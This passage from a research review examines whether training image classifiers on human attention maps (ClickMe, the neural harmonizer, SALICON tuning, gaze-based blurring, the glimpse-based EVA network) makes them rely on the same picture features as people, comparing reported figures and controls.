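H is the list of similarities judged by people, Z is the list computed from the network, and ρ is their rank correlation. If the correlation is 0.600 with every channel and 0.599 without channel k, the channel's score is 0.001, which means it contributes slightly to the agreement with people. Average scores were rarely higher than 0.001. Still, when the researchers chose the best channels using 80% of the judgements, those channels predicted the remaining 20% better than the full set of channels did, for all six groups of pictures.

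To make a heat map for one picture, they calculated the scores from its similarities to the other 119 pictures in its group and set negative scores to zero. They then averaged the channels' grids, giving more weight to channels with higher scores. To compare this heat map with the output of the gaze predictor TranSalNet, they took the 5% of pixels most important for comparing pictures and the 5% most likely to attract gaze. They divided the fraction of gaze pixels that were also important by the fraction of all other pixels that were important. A ratio of 1 means no relation. For a single picture, a ratio of 6 means that 24% of the top pixels in one map are also top pixels in the other, and a ratio of 30 means that 61% are.

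For a VGG-16 trained on Ecoset, the average ratio was 30.8 for animals, 6.4 for vegetables and 6.1 for furniture, and it varied widely between pictures. Some of the overlap may come from centre bias. The exceptions are more informative. A monkey's face was likely to attract gaze but didn't matter for comparing the monkey with other animals. On a truck, a banner of colourful peppers was likely to attract gaze, but the wheels mattered for comparison, probably because the lower part of a vehicle distinguishes trucks from trains and motorcycles.

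The maps depend on the network as well as on people. Maps from networks trained on Ecoset and maps from networks trained on ImageNet had a median correlation of 0.80 for animals and 0.56 for vegetables. If people used a property that VGG-16 doesn't represent, none of its channels could reveal it. The maps also can't show whether the truck's wheels mattered because of their round outline or their dark rubber. To test this, researchers could smooth or shuffle only the highlighted region and check whether people's judgements and the network's change in the same way.

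## Does training networks on human attention make them see more like people?

Researchers can train a network to match human attention maps by penalising it whenever its own map differs from a person's. This should make the maps more alike, but it is harder to tell whether the network has started to rely on the features people use or has only learned to produce the required map.

### An attention module trained on ClickMe maps

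Linsley and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced ClickMe. They added attention modules to six layers of a ResNet-50. Each module computes a mask with values between −1 and 1 and multiplies the layer's values by it, so it can weaken or even reverse what the layer passes on. The training loss included a penalty for masks that differed from the human map:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σₗ ‖R ÷ ‖R‖ − Aₗ ÷ ‖Aₗ‖‖

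R is the human map, shrunk to the layer's 14 × 14 grid, and Aₗ is the strength of the mask in each cell of layer l. Dividing each map by its length leaves only its pattern. λ sets the penalty's weight.

The table gives results for ClickMe pictures that the networks had not seen in training. The match is expressed as a percentage of the agreement between two players. Error rates are high because the networks were trained only on the ClickMe pictures, about a sixth of ImageNet.

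| Network | Errors | Match with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 44% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, trained on ClickMe maps | 61.3% | 31% |
| With attention modules, no human maps | 53.9% | 64% |
| With attention modules, trained on boxes | 58.1% | 76% |
| With attention modules, trained on ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 89% |

The boxes were rectangles drawn around the ClickMe maps, so they kept the rough location but lost the detail. Training on them made the network match people better but also make more errors, which suggests that the benefit of the human maps came from their detail. The benefit shrank when the researchers trained on all of ImageNet, using human maps where they had them. The error rate fell from 27.3% to 26.2% with ClickMe maps and was 27.2% with boxes.

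### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues developed a method that needs no attention module and works on any network that has gradients. For each picture with a ClickMe map, their *neural harmonizer* adds five steps to ordinary training:

1. Compute the network's gradient map for the picture.
2. Make a series of blurred, progressively smaller copies of this map and of the human map.
3. Standardise every copy by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
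4. Replace negative values with zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each size, and add the total to the classification loss.

The complete loss is:

loss = λ₁ × Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ × Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g is the gradient map, h is the human map, and Pᵢ makes the copy at size i. The function z standardises a map, and the ⁺ sign stands for step 4. The last term penalises large weights θⱼ and is also common in ordinary training.

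Suppose a picture has four regions: a dog's head, the sky, the dog's legs and the grass. The human map gives them 5, 1, 5 and 1, and the network's map gives them 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both maps have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Replacing the negative values with zero gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). These differ by 1 at the head and by 1 at the grass, so the distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41. Training reduces this distance by making the score more sensitive to the head and less sensitive to the grass.

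The smaller copies are included because players painted their maps with a mouse, so the maps aren't accurate to the pixel. If a player marked the dog's eye and the network's gradient is largest at the muzzle, the maps differ at full size but match in the smaller copies.

Of the four networks Fel and colleagues harmonized, a vision transformer changed most. Its alignment score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, or from a raw correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48. The best standard network in their comparison of 84 had reached 38%. The transformer's accuracy also rose by 4%. The researchers report that a VGG16 and a ResNet50 trained with the same settings, but without human maps, only matched their published accuracy. They mention no such check for the transformer, so some of its gain may have come from the settings.

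*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) later reported on 14 harmonized networks with six architectures. All had alignment scores of at least 45%. The seven networks with accuracies between 75% and 76% scored 71% to 75% on alignment, while the six with accuracies above 77% scored 45% to 59%. Harmonizing therefore raised alignment scores but did not clearly remove the trade-off between accuracy and alignment, though six architectures are too few to establish a trend.

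### Tuning only the attention weights

Knights changed much less of the network. The starting point was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, and only the parts that compute attention could change, about a third of its parameters. The human maps came from SALICON. The loss had two parts with equal weight:

loss = change in the class token + KL divergence between attention rollout and the human map

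The first part penalises any difference between the class token in the last layer and that of the original network. A control network had the same training but with shuffled maps, so each picture came with the human map of another picture.

The network trained on matching maps agreed with people more closely than the original network or the control did on all five scores that Knights used. The table shows how far it also acquired three human tendencies. The first two rows give the difference in attention density between two kinds of object. The third row measures how widely attention is spread, and lower numbers mean more concentrated attention.

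| | Original | Shuffled maps | Matching maps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living minus non-living things | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Small minus large objects | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Spread of attention, in bits | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

The network's preference for living things moved only about 14% of the way towards people's, and training on shuffled maps produced half of that change. A shuffled map doesn't show where the animal is in a given picture, but it still reflects people's habit of looking near the centre. Networks learn this habit easily from human data, as the gaze predictors in *Human versus Computer Vision* did. If people and animals tend to be near the centre, that habit alone would raise their share of attention.

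Knights also reports that the preference grew significantly, but the test compared only attention on living things, which rose from 0.33 to 0.36. In the rounded figures, attention on non-living things rose just as much, from 0.30 to 0.33. The clearest effect is therefore a shift of attention from the background to objects of both kinds.

Tuning did not change accuracy. On ImageNet, the data were 222 times as likely if the original and tuned networks were equally accurate as if they weren't, and results were similar on distorted pictures and on photographs of objects in unusual positions. This is partly because the network computes its label from the class token, and the training loss penalised any change in that token.

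The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to the lack of a separate attention mechanism, since shifting a convolutional network's map means changing the weights that also detect its features. That may be part of the reason, but Fel and colleagues harmonized a ResNet50 and a VGG16 and improved both their alignment and their accuracy. The failure may be due more to this procedure, which tuned one block of an already trained network through Grad-CAM, than to a general limitation of convolutional networks.

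### Blurring what people ignore

Researchers can also alter the training pictures instead of the loss. In *Guiding visual attention in deep convolutional neural networks based on human eye movements*, Van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022) tracked the gaze of 48 people as they sorted photographs into 12 categories. They then trained versions of AlexNet on the same photographs. For the "human-like" version, they blurred the least-viewed parts, about 76% of each picture. For the opposite version, they blurred the most-viewed parts. The table gives results on new pictures, where the match is the median correlation between Grad-CAM and gaze.

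| Training pictures | Accuracy | Match with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Least-viewed parts blurred | 82.2% | 0.23 |
| Most-viewed parts blurred | 81.1% | 0.10 |

Blurring what people looked at made the network's maps less human-like, especially for pictures with faces, but blurring everything else didn't make them more human-like. One possible reason is that the researchers retrained only AlexNet's last layer, which could change the weight given to existing features but couldn't add new ones. If training on unaltered images had already favoured the most human-like of those features, the maps had little room to improve.

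These networks were not trained to produce a particular map, so the drop from 0.24 to 0.10 is better evidence of a change in what they used than an equally large change would be if the map had been the training target.

### Has the reliance changed, or only the map?

The gradient is a property of the network's calculations, so harmonizing a network does change how its score responds to very small changes in the picture. It doesn't follow that the network needs different parts of the picture. Suppose a picture contains face evidence a and background evidence b, both equal to 2, and consider two possible networks:

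| Score | Gradient for face, background | Drop when face, background is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: a + b | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| After training: a + 2 × min(b, 1) | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second network's gradient map marks only the face, as a human map would. It leaves out the background because small changes there no longer affect the score much. But covering the whole background still halves the score, so training has changed the map without changing how much the network relies on the background.

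Attention rollout allows an even looser connection, because it ignores the values that the attention weights multiply. Knights argues that copying the human maps can't explain why the tuned network's preference for large objects reversed. But the human maps favour small objects, so a network that learned to copy them would acquire that preference too. All the evidence of greater human-likeness comes from rollout, the same kind of map that the loss had trained. And if tuning leaves the class token unchanged for every picture, including partly hidden ones, the labels must depend on the same parts of the picture as before.

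Several kinds of test can separate the two possibilities, and the studies ran different ones:

| Study | Match on new pictures | A different kind of map | Hiding parts of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, attention modules | Better | Looked more human | Not tested |
| Fel and colleagues, harmonizer | Better | No closer to people | More like people |
| Knights, attention weights | Better | Not tested | Not tested |
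| van Dyck and colleagues, blurring | No better, or worse | Less human after the opposite blurring | Not tested |

Linsley and colleagues also applied their networks to new pictures, 2,055 photographs from a different collection called COCO. After training on ClickMe maps, the regions with the strongest attention overlapped the outlines of animals and vehicles with an intersection over union of 0.26, compared with 0.03 without that training. Harmonized networks also matched the Clicktionary maps better, although none of those pictures were in ClickMe. These results rule out memorised maps, but they can't rule out a network like the one in the example above, because its misleading gradient would appear on new pictures too.

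Linsley and colleagues had trained their network's attention masks on human maps, so they could use smoothed gradients as a separate check. On 200 new pictures, the gradients highlighted animals' faces and cars' wheels and headlights, whereas without human maps they favoured whole bodies and the surroundings. The researchers judged this by eye. Fel and colleagues computed attention rollout for the harmonized vision transformer, and its correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.38, compared with 0.393 for the standard version. They conclude that harmonizing changed how the network turns information into a decision, not where it directs attention. This is possible, since rollout misses everything outside the attention weights, but the rollout maps don't support the result from the maps that were trained to match people's.

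The best evidence comes from the speeded task in which people and networks had to detect animals when shown only the most important parts of a picture. The harmonized networks became more like people at this task without being trained for it, especially the vision transformer. In the example above, a network shown only the face would score 2 both before and after training, so that kind of change would not make it more like people at this task.

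But the task never showed parts that people consider unimportant, so harmonizing may have made the transformer better at handling any small fragment on a scrambled background. If harmonized networks improved only on the important parts, and hiding the background reduced their accuracy less than it did before harmonizing, the natural explanation would be that they had changed which features they rely on.

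In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 pictures that made a network give it a different label. The changes matched the parts people had marked, such as a monkey's face, more closely for harmonized networks than for any of the standard networks. Among the standard networks, the correlation between the changes and ClickMe maps ranged from 0.38 for one moderately accurate network down to −0.15 for the most accurate. But the search follows the gradient, which is what harmonizing trains. In the example, small changes to the background would also have no effect on the second network, although it still depends on the background.

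In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested harmonized networks without using maps of the networks. They compared how well six harmonized networks and 135 others predicted how neurons in two monkeys responded to different places in a picture. The harmonized networks predicted responses to held-out pictures significantly better than the best of the others. So the training changed the features inside the network, not just its gradients. However, each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces. ClickMe players also tended to mark faces, which may have given the harmonized networks an advantage that wouldn't extend to other neurons.

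### Why better accuracy isn't enough

A network trained on human attention may become more accurate without learning anything useful from people. In research on answering questions about pictures, *Taking a HINT* (2019) reported a 5% improvement from human attention maps for just 1.5% of a dataset. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) then repeated this kind of training with the maps inverted, so that they pointed to the regions people had found irrelevant. The results were within 0.3% of those with the correct maps. The extra task had apparently helped for some reason other than the content of the maps, perhaps by making it harder for the network to memorise answers.

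The same could be true of the harmonizer's 4%. Fel and colleagues don't describe training a network on inverted ClickMe maps or on maps from other pictures, the control that Knights used. In the earlier ClickMe study, boxes helped less than the more detailed maps, which is partial evidence that the maps' content matters.

In robotics, the source of the maps does seem to matter. *GazeAct* (2026) trained robot controllers to attend where people had looked, and real gaze worked better than the other sources of supervision it compared. The weight of the penalty mattered even more. Averaged over four tasks, the robots' scores rose from 64 without gaze to 77 with a weight of 0.001, then fell to 64 at 0.01 and 38 at 10. A heavy penalty probably hurt because a robot sometimes needs information from places where people don't look.

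Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while the maps become more trustworthy. *CAMAL* (2026) trained attention on object outlines instead of human maps, and found consistent improvements in the attention's faithfulness but smaller ones in performance.

### A network that has to look around

All of these methods start with a network that takes in the whole picture at once. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) instead uses a network that takes in a few small glimpses in turn and was trained without human gaze data. At each step, the network receives a sharp patch and a coarse view of the surroundings, updates its memory, and selects the next place to look. After the last glimpse it classifies the object, and training rewards its choices of location if the classification is correct.

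This process has two further mechanisms. One makes the next location more random when the network's recent errors differ from their longer-term average, which encourages exploration when the network is uncertain. The other is a gate that controls how much new information reaches the part that classifies the object.

The researchers compared the order and position of the glimpses with human gaze on CIFAR-10. Their score corrects for centre bias, so a network that always looked at the centre would get roughly zero.

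| Network | Accuracy | Match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, an early glimpse-based network | 62.3% | −0.041 |
| EVA without the two control mechanisms | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| EVA without its convolutional network | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA with a pretrained network | 76.1% | 0.080 |
| Gazeformer, trained to predict gaze | not applicable | 0.068 |

Pan and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", in which better features make a network more accurate but reduce its need to look around as people do. The second row fits this idea. But adding the convolutional network to the rest of EVA raised accuracy by 17 points without lowering the match on this score, although the match became slightly worse on the other four reported scores. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't always reduce the match by the same amount. The scores are also low in absolute terms, even for the program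 trained on gaze.

EVA's design partly avoids the question of whether a map is faithful. The network can't use fine detail from outside its glimpses, so the list of glimpses limits what it could have relied on, without any attribution method. The limit is loose because the network also receives the coarse view, and some glimpses may not affect the answer. The design also lowers accuracy. On 100 categories from ImageNet, a pretrained version of EVA named 71.9% of the pictures correctly, compared with 80.4% for a pretrained MobileNet that received the whole picture.
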